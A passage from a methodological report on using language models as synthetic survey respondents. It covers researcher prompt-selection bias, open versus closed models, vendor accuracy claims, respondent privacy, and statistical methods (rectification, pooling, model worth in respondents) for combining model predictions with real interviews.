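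Cummins then returned to a test by Argyle and colleagues, which examined whether characteristics and attitudes are related in the same way in simulated answers as in human ones. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, which means the simulated pattern accounted for between 5% and 71% of the variation in the human one.

A researcher can get the answer they want by trying just a few prompts. Suppose that estimates of support for a policy are normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 46% and a standard deviation of five points. About 21% of prompts would then show majority support. If the results were independent, a researcher who tried ten prompts would have a 91% chance of finding at least one majority. Results from similar prompts are related, so the actual chance would be lower, but still high.

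Honest researchers face a milder version of the problem, because the model with the highest score among 47 has probably also been lucky. *Probable but Not Valid* warns that the score of its own winner, MiniMax M3, is biased upwards for this reason. Small details can also affect results. Huang and Lee found that the way the profile presented income changed how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, though not the direction of each model's bias.

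Neither AAPOR's Code nor the list of enhanced disclosures covers how many other set-ups the researcher tried, although Rothschild and colleagues advise documenting all decisions. A stronger safeguard is to choose the method using one set of questions and report its accuracy on another, or to register the method before the human results exist, as the Baltimore study did. If neither is possible, the researcher can report the results of every set-up instead of only the best one.

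### What can a researcher inspect, freeze and retrain?

Stoltz and colleagues recommend that social scientists start with small, open models. "Open" can mean that the developer has released only the weights, or the training text and code as well.

| | Closed (GPT-6, Claude) | Open weights (Llama, Qwen) | Open training data (OLMo, Pythia, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Answers, and sometimes a few token probabilities | Weights and all option probabilities | Training text and code as well |
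| Freeze | No, the provider decides | Yes, by keeping a copy | Yes, by keeping a copy |
| Retrain | Only through services the provider offers | Further training from the released weights | Further training, or a new model from the beginning |
| Search the training text for survey results | No | No | Yes |

Open weights solve most of the problem of repeating a study. Researchers can store and share a copy of the model, and no later update will change it. They still have to record how they ran it, including whether they compressed it. Many people run compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely, because a model with 70 billion parameters needs 280 gigabytes of memory at the full 32 bits per weight.

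Open weights reveal little about a model's training text. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, for instance, but Stoltz and colleagues note that it described their training text only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. If the training text were open, a researcher could search it for a survey's published results instead of using dates to infer whether the model was trained on them. But open training text may not stay available. EleutherAI, a non-profit, trained 16 Pythia models on the same public text in the same order, but it has since stopped offering that text for download because of copyright problems.

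The most accurate models in the tests described earlier were usually closed, so choosing an open model often means losing accuracy. Stoltz and colleagues doubt that non-profits can keep up with companies on their own. The loss of accuracy may be small on familiar material, where the specialised European model matched Claude, though it did not do so on new questions. An organisation might therefore use a frozen open model for a trend line, where comparability matters most, and a closed one for a single estimate on a new subject.

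The case for building research tools instead of using commercial ones goes back at least to Bail's *Can Generative AI Improve Social Science?* (2024). Bail expected generative AI to help with surveys and experiments but saw problems with bias, ethics and replication. He argued that social scientists could address many of these problems by building open-source infrastructure for research on human behaviour, which would also give more researchers access to good tools.

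Since then, researchers have built many of the parts. SubPOP and SocSci210 supply training data, Twin-2K-500 supplies data on people to simulate, and SimBench supplies a common test. Shared data of this kind made the replication in *Population Fidelity* possible. But the survey-trained models mostly start from Llama, Mistral or Qwen, whose developers haven't released their full training text. Date-limited models such as DatedGPT give researchers control over that text, but they are small and weak. Nobody appears to have combined open training text, survey training and regular, tested updates in one maintained model.

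### What sellers publish

Sellers of synthetic panels tend to publish accuracy figures and little else. One example is StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* (2026), a one-page sales document for digital twins that the company says are based on the real behaviour of more than 100 million US adults. StatSocial claims an average error of 3.3 points across 30 studies, measured against published results from Pew, Gallup and others. It advertises this as "probability-panel accuracy", although its own comparison table lists the typical error of a probability panel as slightly lower, at 1 to 3 points.

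The document names no language model and shows no prompts, questions or dates. Without these details, buyers can't tell whether the benchmark results were already in the model's training text, or whether the company ran more than these 30 studies. The document also doesn't define the error. If 3.3 points is the average error per answer option, the share of answers assigned to the wrong option is 3.3% for questions with two options but 9.9% for questions with six.

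StatSocial also reports that its twins came within 0.7 points of each candidate's share of the 2024 popular vote. The two errors go in opposite directions, so the twins showed Trump ahead by 0.1 points when his real lead was 1.5. More importantly, the document dates from 2026, after the result was known, and it doesn't mention any prediction recorded before the election.

Some sellers mix generated answers with real ones. *Research at the Speed of Thought* (Colwell, Ruvalcaba and Lecerf, 2026), a paper from the WIN association, tested three such systems in Mexico, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Indonesia. It compared datasets that were 50% or 30% synthetic with fully human data and found the highest fidelity at 30%. A smaller synthetic share would favour that result however good the model was, because it dilutes the model's error. If the true figure is 50% and the model's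 answer is 60%, a half-synthetic dataset gives 55% and a 30% synthetic one gives 53%. The useful figure for a buyer is the error of the synthetic part alone.

A high accuracy percentage can also come from a different task than the one a client has in mind. Ipsos' *Transforming Research Through Synthetic Data* claims 98.2% accuracy for synthesised cancer treatment data. Reproducing the patterns in an existing medical dataset is much easier than predicting answers to a question that nobody has asked, so the figure does not show how accurate synthetic data would be in opinion research.

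Independent tests are more informative. The consultancy STRAT7 judges providers on accuracy, consistency, variation, what drives people's choices, and how people fall into segments. STRAT7's *synthetic data is this as good as it gets* (2026) describes these criteria as tougher than the ones providers tend to use on themselves. Its 2026 round also compared how real and synthetic data had changed since 2025, a test that is hard to pass by repeating old results. A company can disclose much more than StatSocial does. Verasight's reports on THESEUS name the model, explain each step and give the error for each question, including the large errors.

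### Whose answers trained the model?

Training a model on survey data reuses answers that people gave for another purpose. Someone who agreed to answer a university's questions about transport may not expect those answers to help a company simulate the public for years afterwards. Courtright notes that this may be a material change from the original purpose. She advises researchers to explain modelling and simulation clearly when they ask for consent, and to consider whether data collected without such consent are suitable.

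This is awkward for anyone building a survey model, because the most valuable data are in archives compiled before anyone thought of building one. ICC/ESOMAR permits the reuse of personal data if it fits the original purpose, wasn't excluded when the data were collected and won't directly harm the people concerned. Researchers must also honour individual requests not to reuse data. In Europe, data protection law adds further conditions. EFAMRO and Esomar (2026), two industry bodies, welcomed the European Data Protection Board's efforts to clarify how these apply to scientific research.

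The privacy risk depends heavily on what the model learns from. Cao et al. and Suh et al. trained their models on the share of each group that chose each answer, and these data contain no individual records. A model that reproduces a person's full set of answers has to learn from complete questionnaires. Ten questions with four options each allow more than a million combinations, so a full record may be unique even without a name. In *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, Lin and Slavković cite evidence that machine learning models can leak their training data. They argue that the risk grows as people reuse survey data and link them to other sources, so a dataset that was safe on release may not stay safe. Adding random noise to the data protects respondents but adds error that researchers have to include in their stated uncertainty.

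Digital twins raise the issue even when no model is trained, because the researcher puts a real person's answers into the prompt. With a hosted model, those answers go to another company. Rothschild and colleagues warn that hosted platforms, especially their consumer versions, may keep personal data or use it for training. Running an open model locally avoids sending the answers to another company but makes the researcher responsible for security.

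Under the ICC/ESOMAR code, researchers must delete the personal data of anyone who withdraws, where this is feasible and doesn't compromise results already collected. Deleting a person's data from a file is easy, but the reliable way to remove its influence from a trained model is to retrain without it. Retraining is affordable for a small set of added weights but very expensive for a large model trained from scratch.

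Privacy can conflict with repeatability. Publishing a survey model's weights lets other researchers repeat a study exactly, but it also lets anyone try to extract respondents' answers from the model as often as they like. A model trained only on published tables largely avoids this conflict, but it can't learn from them how one person's answers relate to each other.

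## How can model answers be combined with real interviews so that the error is known?

A few hundred real interviews can correct a model's answers and give an estimate whose margin of error accounts for the model's bias. Most of the estimate's precision still comes from the interviews. In tests on real surveys, adding a language model has usually improved precision about as much as interviewing a few per cent more people, or a few dozen. The gain is much larger when the model receives some of the survey's real results before it answers.

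### Why more synthetic responses don't help

The expected squared error of an estimate from k synthetic responses is

bias² + v/k

where v is the variance of a single response. More responses shrink only the second term. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate this with a question to which 40% of people would say yes but the model says yes 60% of the time. With ten responses, the usual 95% margin around the model's figure is about 30 points, which is wide enough to include the truth. With 100 responses it is 10 points, which is too narrow.

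### Correcting the model with interviews

Statisticians can remove this bias through rectification, most often with a method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Let y be a person's real answer and f the model's prediction for that person. Across the population,

average of y = average of f + average of (y − f)

A researcher can compute the first average on the right for a very large number of people because it requires only profiles for the model, not interviews. The second is the model's average error, which the researcher can estimate from a much smaller random sample of interviews.

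Suppose a model predicts 70% support for a policy among 10,000 people whose profiles come from a census file. A pollster interviews 400 people drawn at random from the same population. The model predicts 68% support among these 400, but only 60% of them actually support the policy. The corrected estimate is

70 + (60 − 68) = 62%

This is higher than the 60% in the interviews because the 400 people seem to be slightly unrepresentative. Based on their profiles, the model predicted two points less support among them than in the population, perhaps because the sample included too many older people. The correction adds the two points back.

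*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias cancels out because its average for the interviewed people and its average for everyone have the same expected value. If the model overstated everyone's support by another ten points, it would predict 80% and 78%, and the estimate would still be 62%.

This works only if the interviews and the profiles represent the same population and record characteristics in the same way, and if the model hasn't learned from the interviews used to correct it. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu show how to apply survey weights to both averages, but warn that rectification corrects the model's errors and not bias from nonresponse or from people missing from the sampling list. They also point out that survey statisticians have long known this calculation as the difference estimator.

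### How much precision the model adds

With N profiles and n interviews, the variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

while that of the interviews alone is Var(y)/n. When N is large, the first term almost vanishes, so the correction helps if the model's mistakes vary less than the answers themselves. That isn't guaranteed. The table continues the example, assuming that the model predicts yes or no for each person.

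| Estimate | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 predictions, uncorrected | 0.9, but around the wrong figure |
| 400 interviews alone | 4.8 |
| Corrected, model right about 90% of people | 3.1 |
| Corrected, model right about 70% of people | 5.4 |
| The same model with a tuned weight | 4.5 |

The model that is right about 70% of people makes the estimate worse, because its mistakes add more noise than its predictions remove. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a weight λ between 0 and 1. The estimate in the example becomes 60 + λ × (70 − 68), so a weight of 0 leaves the model out and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For the weaker model, the best weight is about 0.36, which gives an estimate of 60.7%.

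If N is large and λ is well chosen, n interviews have the precision of

n / (1 − R²)

interviews, where R is the correlation between the predictions and people's answers. An R² of 0.10 is worth 11% more interviews, and an R² of 0.40 is worth 67% more. The correlation between digital twins and their humans, about 0.2 in the largest test, would be worth only 4%.

Rectification therefore depends on predicting individuals' answers accurately, which a survey of the public otherwise rarely needs. Suppose a model gives every person a 60% chance of supporting the policy, and 60% of the public does support it. The model's national estimate is perfect, but it adds nothing to the interviews, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't show whether the people interviewed were unusual.

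A rectified estimate should use the model's probabilities rather than answers drawn at random from them. Suppose the probabilities are well calibrated and have an R² of 0.10. If a researcher draws one answer for each person, R² falls to 0.10² = 0.01 and the gain falls from 11% to 1%. A simulated data file does need those draws, because they give it realistic variety.

For many questions, the best weight to give a model's answers is zero. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, calculated this weight for 68 questions that GPT-4o had answered as digital twins of real people, and it was zero for 26. In a large US election survey with predictions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was zero for 40 of 133 questions. GPT-4o agreed with people fairly often on average, so the usual accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

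### Training the model or correcting it?

Krsteski and colleagues tested rectification with 100 human answers on three questions: how many calories Americans eat in a day, whether they live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four small models, with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. Uncorrected estimates were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on the method. With a tuned weight, the errors fell to between 3% and 5%.

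Most of that improvement comes from the human answers. The average weight on the model was 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to what the 100 people had said. Much of the remaining error may be sampling error. For example, if answers about living standards have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average of 100 people would typically miss the true mean of 3.16 by about 3%.

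Added precision is the better test, and the gains were small. Describing each person's past answers in the prompt improved precision, on average, as much as adding 7% more interviews would. The largest gain, on calories, was equivalent to 14% more. The two fine-tuned versions gave the equivalent of less than 2% more interviews, although they had the smallest errors after correction. One of them, trained on Pew's opinion questions (SubPOP), was off by 181% on calories before correction. Giving the model's answers full weight made every method less precise than the interviews alone.

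Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about diet between training the model and correcting it, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The error was smallest with 200 answers for training and 800 for correction. Precision was highest with the opposite split, but that result was very uncertain. They recommend using most of the answers for correction unless the aim is a good model for later questions. Choi and colleagues conclude that prompting, fine-tuning and rectification complement each other.

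A correction based on the national total can also make a group's estimate worse. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the answers about diet by the same amount and checked seven groups. The error fell for six but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. To guarantee a group's estimate, a researcher has to base the correction on interviews with that group.

### Augmenting large surveys

Sociologists call the combination of human answers and corrected model predictions the mixed subjects design, which Broska, Howes and van Loon introduced in 2025. It treats a language model's predictions as potentially informative observations and uses the human answers to determine their value. Wei and Zhu tested whether the design improves large public surveys, using 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from a 2017 government survey. The profiles used for the model's predictions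 came from census microdata on more than three million Americans.

The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating the mean answer to a question.

| Source of predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional models trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Conventional models trained on the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

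For an opinion question that all 3,544 people in the General Social Survey answered, a 2.8% gain is worth about 100 more interviews. That is useful if the predictions are cheap, but a conventional model trained on past surveys would add more than twice as much. Gains for regression coefficients were generally smaller, so a researcher who wants to know how education affects an opinion can't assume a gain for the average answer will also apply to that estimate.

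Language models outperformed conventional models that had little training data. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A language model is therefore most useful for a new question, when there are no answers to train on.

The comparison is limited because Wei and Zhu didn't use the strongest models of late 2026 and because the profiles contained only facts that the census also records, such as age, education and occupation. Party identification would improve predictions of many opinions, but a researcher can use it only if it is known for everyone in the large file. A survey organisation has this kind of information for its own panel. It could ask 1,000 of 10,000 members a new question and use the panel's earlier answers to predict how the other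 9,000 would respond, though it would still have to weight the panel to match the public.

The larger saving may come from deciding where to use the interviews. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the variance that remains after the best correction a question's rectification difficulty, A. If all questions are equally important and cost the same, the number of people who answer each should be proportional to its √A. Suppose A is 0.24 for one question and 0.06 for another, and the budget covers 600 answers. With 400 answers for the first and 200 for the second, the two variances add up to 0.0009, compared with 0.0010 for an even split.

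For a new survey, A is unknown until people answer, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted it from the wording of each question and the results of past surveys. The whole procedure reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% on the digital-twin questions and 10.5% on the election survey, compared with 3.6% and 1.5% for correction with equal numbers of interviews.

### What is a model worth in respondents?

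Rectification requires a prediction for each interviewed person. Bang and colleagues describe a simpler method that needs only the model's estimate of the percentages. If a share θ of the population chooses an option, the variance of one person's answer, added up over the options, is V = Σ θ(1 − θ), and n random respondents have an expected squared error of V/n. If G is the model's mean squared error over many questions, setting G equal to V/r gives its worth in respondents:

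r = V / G

On a question that splits 60/40, V is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A model as accurate as a random sample of 23 respondents is typically off by √(0.24/23), or about 10 percentage points, on each share.

To combine the model with interviews, a researcher treats its estimate as the answers of w extra people:

(n × interview result + w × model's estimate) / (n + w)

Because the interviews' sampling error is independent of the model's error, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of

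V × (n + w²/r) / (n + w)²

This is smallest when w = r, where it equals V/(n + r). Combining the interviews with the model is therefore as accurate as interviewing n + r respondents.

Suppose 100 interviews on the 60/40 question find 58% support, and a model worth 23 interviews estimates 70%. The pooled estimate is (100 × 58 + 23 × 70)/123 = 60.2%. Adding the model lowers the typical error from √(0.24/100) = 4.9 points to √(0.24/123) = 4.4 points. Alternatively, the pollster could conduct only 77 interviews and keep the error at 4.9 points. With 1,000 interviews, the model barely lowers the error, from 1.55 to 1.53 points.

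Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers on 961 questions from seven established survey programmes and on the 250 questions from new polls. The models estimated percentages without searching the web. The table shows some of the models alongside three methods that need no model.

| Source of the estimate | Worth on older surveys | Worth on new polls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 4 | 5 |
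| Average result of other questions with the same options | 8 | 13 |
| Another population's answer to the same question | 10 | 17 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |

The second method was available for only 101 of the new questions, and the third for only 24. The figures for new polls are probably higher because those polls focus on the United States and Western Europe.

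The possible memorisation mentioned earlier concerns Claude Fable 5.2. Its answers were worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on the other six programmes. The 345 figure is imprecise because it rests on 21 questions.

A pollster has to estimate r for a new survey from older ones. Any weight up to 2r gives a smaller average error than ignoring the model, and a weight of 3r increases the squared error by at most 12.5%. Bang and colleagues estimated r for each model on some surveys and used it on others. The estimates were often poor, ranging from 0.07 to about 2 times the true value, but combining model answers with interviews was more accurate than using the interviews alone for every model and dataset, whether there were 5, 20 or 100 interviews.

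### Correction or pooling?

Rectification increases a survey's effective sample size by a percentage, while pooling adds a fixed number of respondents. At Wei and Zhu's 2.8%, rectification adds the equivalent of 3 people to a survey of 100 and 28 to a survey of 1,000. Pooling with a model equivalent to 23 respondents adds 23 to either survey. Pooling is therefore better for smaller surveys, up to about 800 interviews in this example.

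A rectified estimate has a valid margin of error for the question at hand, as long as the sample isn't tiny. Pooling reduces the average error but brings back some of the model's bias. If the model misses a question by 30 points, giving its answer the weight of 23 interviews and pooling it with 100 real ones shifts the expected result by 30 × 23/123 = 5.6 points. That is more than the typical sampling error, and the pollster couldn't detect it from the pooled figure alone.

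The number of respondents a model's estimates are worth is an average over many questions, so the error is known only on average. When Bang and colleagues treated Claude Fable 5.2's estimates as a sample of 23 people, the resulting 95% intervals covered 96% of the published percentages. But the misses can cluster in particular topics or countries, and a client with one important question can't tell whether the interval for that question is a miss. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for such questions and for populations that write little online.

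The measure is also expressed in simple random respondents. Weighting reduces the precision that real respondents provide, so a pollster should use the effective sample size as n. Judging by its published margin of error, Pew's August 2026 survey of 5,166 people was about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,700. The measure also ignores relationships between answers to different questions, which a real respondent's answers preserve.

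### Sixteen models are barely better than one

If one model is worth 23 respondents, it seems natural to buy several and average them. Consider two models whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ. The squared error of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one, so averaging multiplies their worth by

2 / (1 + ρ)

This doubles it if the errors are unrelated, but adds only 11% if ρ is 0.8.

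Real models share most of their errors. The errors of GPT and Claude models of similar strength had correlations between 0.68 and 0.81. Across all 120 pairs of models, combining the two was worth a median of 2.7% more respondents than using the better one alone, about the same gain as running the same model twice. The sixteen models together would be worth 207 respondents if their errors were unrelated, but they were worth 25 even with the best possible weights. On the new polls, the combination was worth 50 respondents, compared with 49 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone.

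This is probably because the models learned from much the same public text and lack the same information. Agreement between them is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. Measured by squared distance, the two strongest models' estimates were almost three times closer to each other than to the real results. When the best model missed a percentage by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

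### Real results make a model worth more

If a model's estimates for two groups share an error, a researcher who knows the true answer for one group can use it to correct the estimate for the other. Suppose a model estimates that 55% of all adults and 70% of young adults support a policy, but a poll finds that 45% of all adults do. If the model overestimates support in both groups by about the same amount, its estimate of the gap between them is still good. Adding that gap to the poll result gives an estimate of 45 + (70 − 55) = 60% for young adults.

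The error of this estimate is the difference between the model's two errors. If they are equally large with a correlation of ρ, the adjustment multiplies the model's worth by

1 / (2(1 − ρ))

At a correlation of 0.8, that is 2.5 times. Below 0.5, the adjustment does harm.

Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from a weekly American poll by The Economist and YouGov, which publishes results for twenty groups defined by characteristics such as age, race and party. The table shows how many randomly chosen members of a group a pollster would have to interview to match the accuracy of each estimate. Assuming that every group answers like the population as a whole was as accurate as interviewing 15 members.

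| Method | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model estimates the group directly | 27 | 17 | 6 |
| Real overall result plus the model's gap | 116 | 81 | 11 |
| Real overall result in the prompt | 163 | 130 | 36 |

On a 60/40 question, an increase from 27 to 163 interviews reduces the typical error from 9.4 to 3.8 points. Most of the increase comes from simple arithmetic, and the model adds more when it can use the overall result directly. The model's knowledge of groups is still essential. A conventional model trained on the question text and the real results, with no language model, was as accurate as 22 interviews.

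Claude Fable 5.2 was worth fewer than 163 interviews for some groups, including Black voters (103) and Hispanic voters (118). Each weekly poll interviews roughly 170 Black and 200 Hispanic voters, so its own samples were more informative. For men and women, whose views are usually close to the average, the overall result alone was worth 179 interviews. The method also depends on an accurate overall result, which came from 1,381 to 3,166 voters in each poll. It is most useful when a survey is large enough for a good national figure but too small for reliable figures on its groups.

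The test of keeping models up to date showed that real results from other questions in the same survey also help. The gain is greatest when the questions form a set, such as favourability ratings of several politicians. When the prompt included at least one real result from the same set, Claude Fable 5.2's worth rose from 23 to 125. For questions without such a match, four strong models gained 28% to 41%, while the other nine gained 2% to 19%.

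Under a fixed budget, asking people every question worked better than asking them half the questions and leaving the rest to the model. Asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with those of Claude Fable 5.2 was equivalent to having 81 respondents per question. Asking 100 people half the questions, and giving the model their answers to help it estimate the other half, was equivalent to having 72. Asking every question was better for all six models in the test.

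### Another way to count respondents

Huang and colleagues also express a model's quality as a number of people, but they derive it from confidence intervals. For each past question with human answers, they build intervals from the first synthetic response, the first two, the first three and so on. They then choose the largest number of responses at which the intervals still include the human result often enough, and use that number for a new question of the same kind. A biased model gets a small number, which makes the interval wide enough to cover its bias.

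A model worth 20 people is like the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. It behaves as if it contained 20 randomly chosen respondents and repeated their answers indefinitely. Asking it 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of what those 20 people think, but no information about anyone else.

By this measure, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on Pew's opinion questions, the best of eight models. On mathematics questions for schoolchildren, all eight were worth about 20 or fewer. The figure of 58 is based on the average position on a five-point scale, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel, rather than on the share of people choosing each option. It therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o beats the newer models that Bang and colleagues tested.

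The two measures also treat large errors differently. Bang and colleagues average the squared errors, whereas Huang and colleagues find the sample size whose margin of error would cover the model's error on nearly all questions. When Bang and colleagues applied a simplified version of this interval measure to their own sixteen models, it gave about half as many respondents as their measure (a median ratio of 0.57) but ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.91). With a slightly less strict definition of "nearly all", the two measures gave the same number. Buyers comparing two vendors' figures therefore need to know which measure each vendor used.

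Both methods work for a new question without interviewing anyone about it, but they rely on it being similar to past questions. Rectification doesn't, because it uses interviews on the new question itself.

### What these methods ask of a model

A model built for use alongside interviews would differ from one built to replace them. It would give the probability that each person chooses each option, because rectification works better with probabilities than with single answers. Its training would need to reward telling people apart as well as matching a group's percentages. Krsteski and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary survey training does little to help models tell people apart.

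The model would also have to stay fixed during a study. Suppose the model in the example predicts 70% for the 10,000 profiles, and the provider then updates it. If the new version predicts 65% instead of 68% for the people interviewed, the corrected estimate becomes 70 + (60 − 65) = 65% instead of 62%, and the margin of error doesn't reflect the mistake.

A model built for survey research should be able to use real results in its prompt, which some models can't do. In a test on party groups in the new polls, estimates from the three smallest open models were only as informative as 3 to 9 respondents, even when the prompt included the overall result. Using that overall result as the estimate for every party was as informative as 11 respondents. Survey training could include examples with some of a survey's results in the prompt and the others as the target.

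The developer would need to publish how useful the model's answers are, separately by topic, country and group, measured on questions outside its training data. Pollsters could then choose a sensible weight for those answers before fieldwork.

Finally, a specialised model that is no more accurate than the best general-purpose one could still be valuable if it made different mistakes. By the formula for averaging, combining Claude Fable 5.2 with an equally good model would add at least 20% to its worth if the correlation between their errors were below 0.67. No pair of similarly strong GPT and Claude models had a correlation that low. Training a model on unpublished survey results might lower the correlation enough, since those results aren't in the public text that the other models share, but Bang and colleagues tested no survey-trained models.
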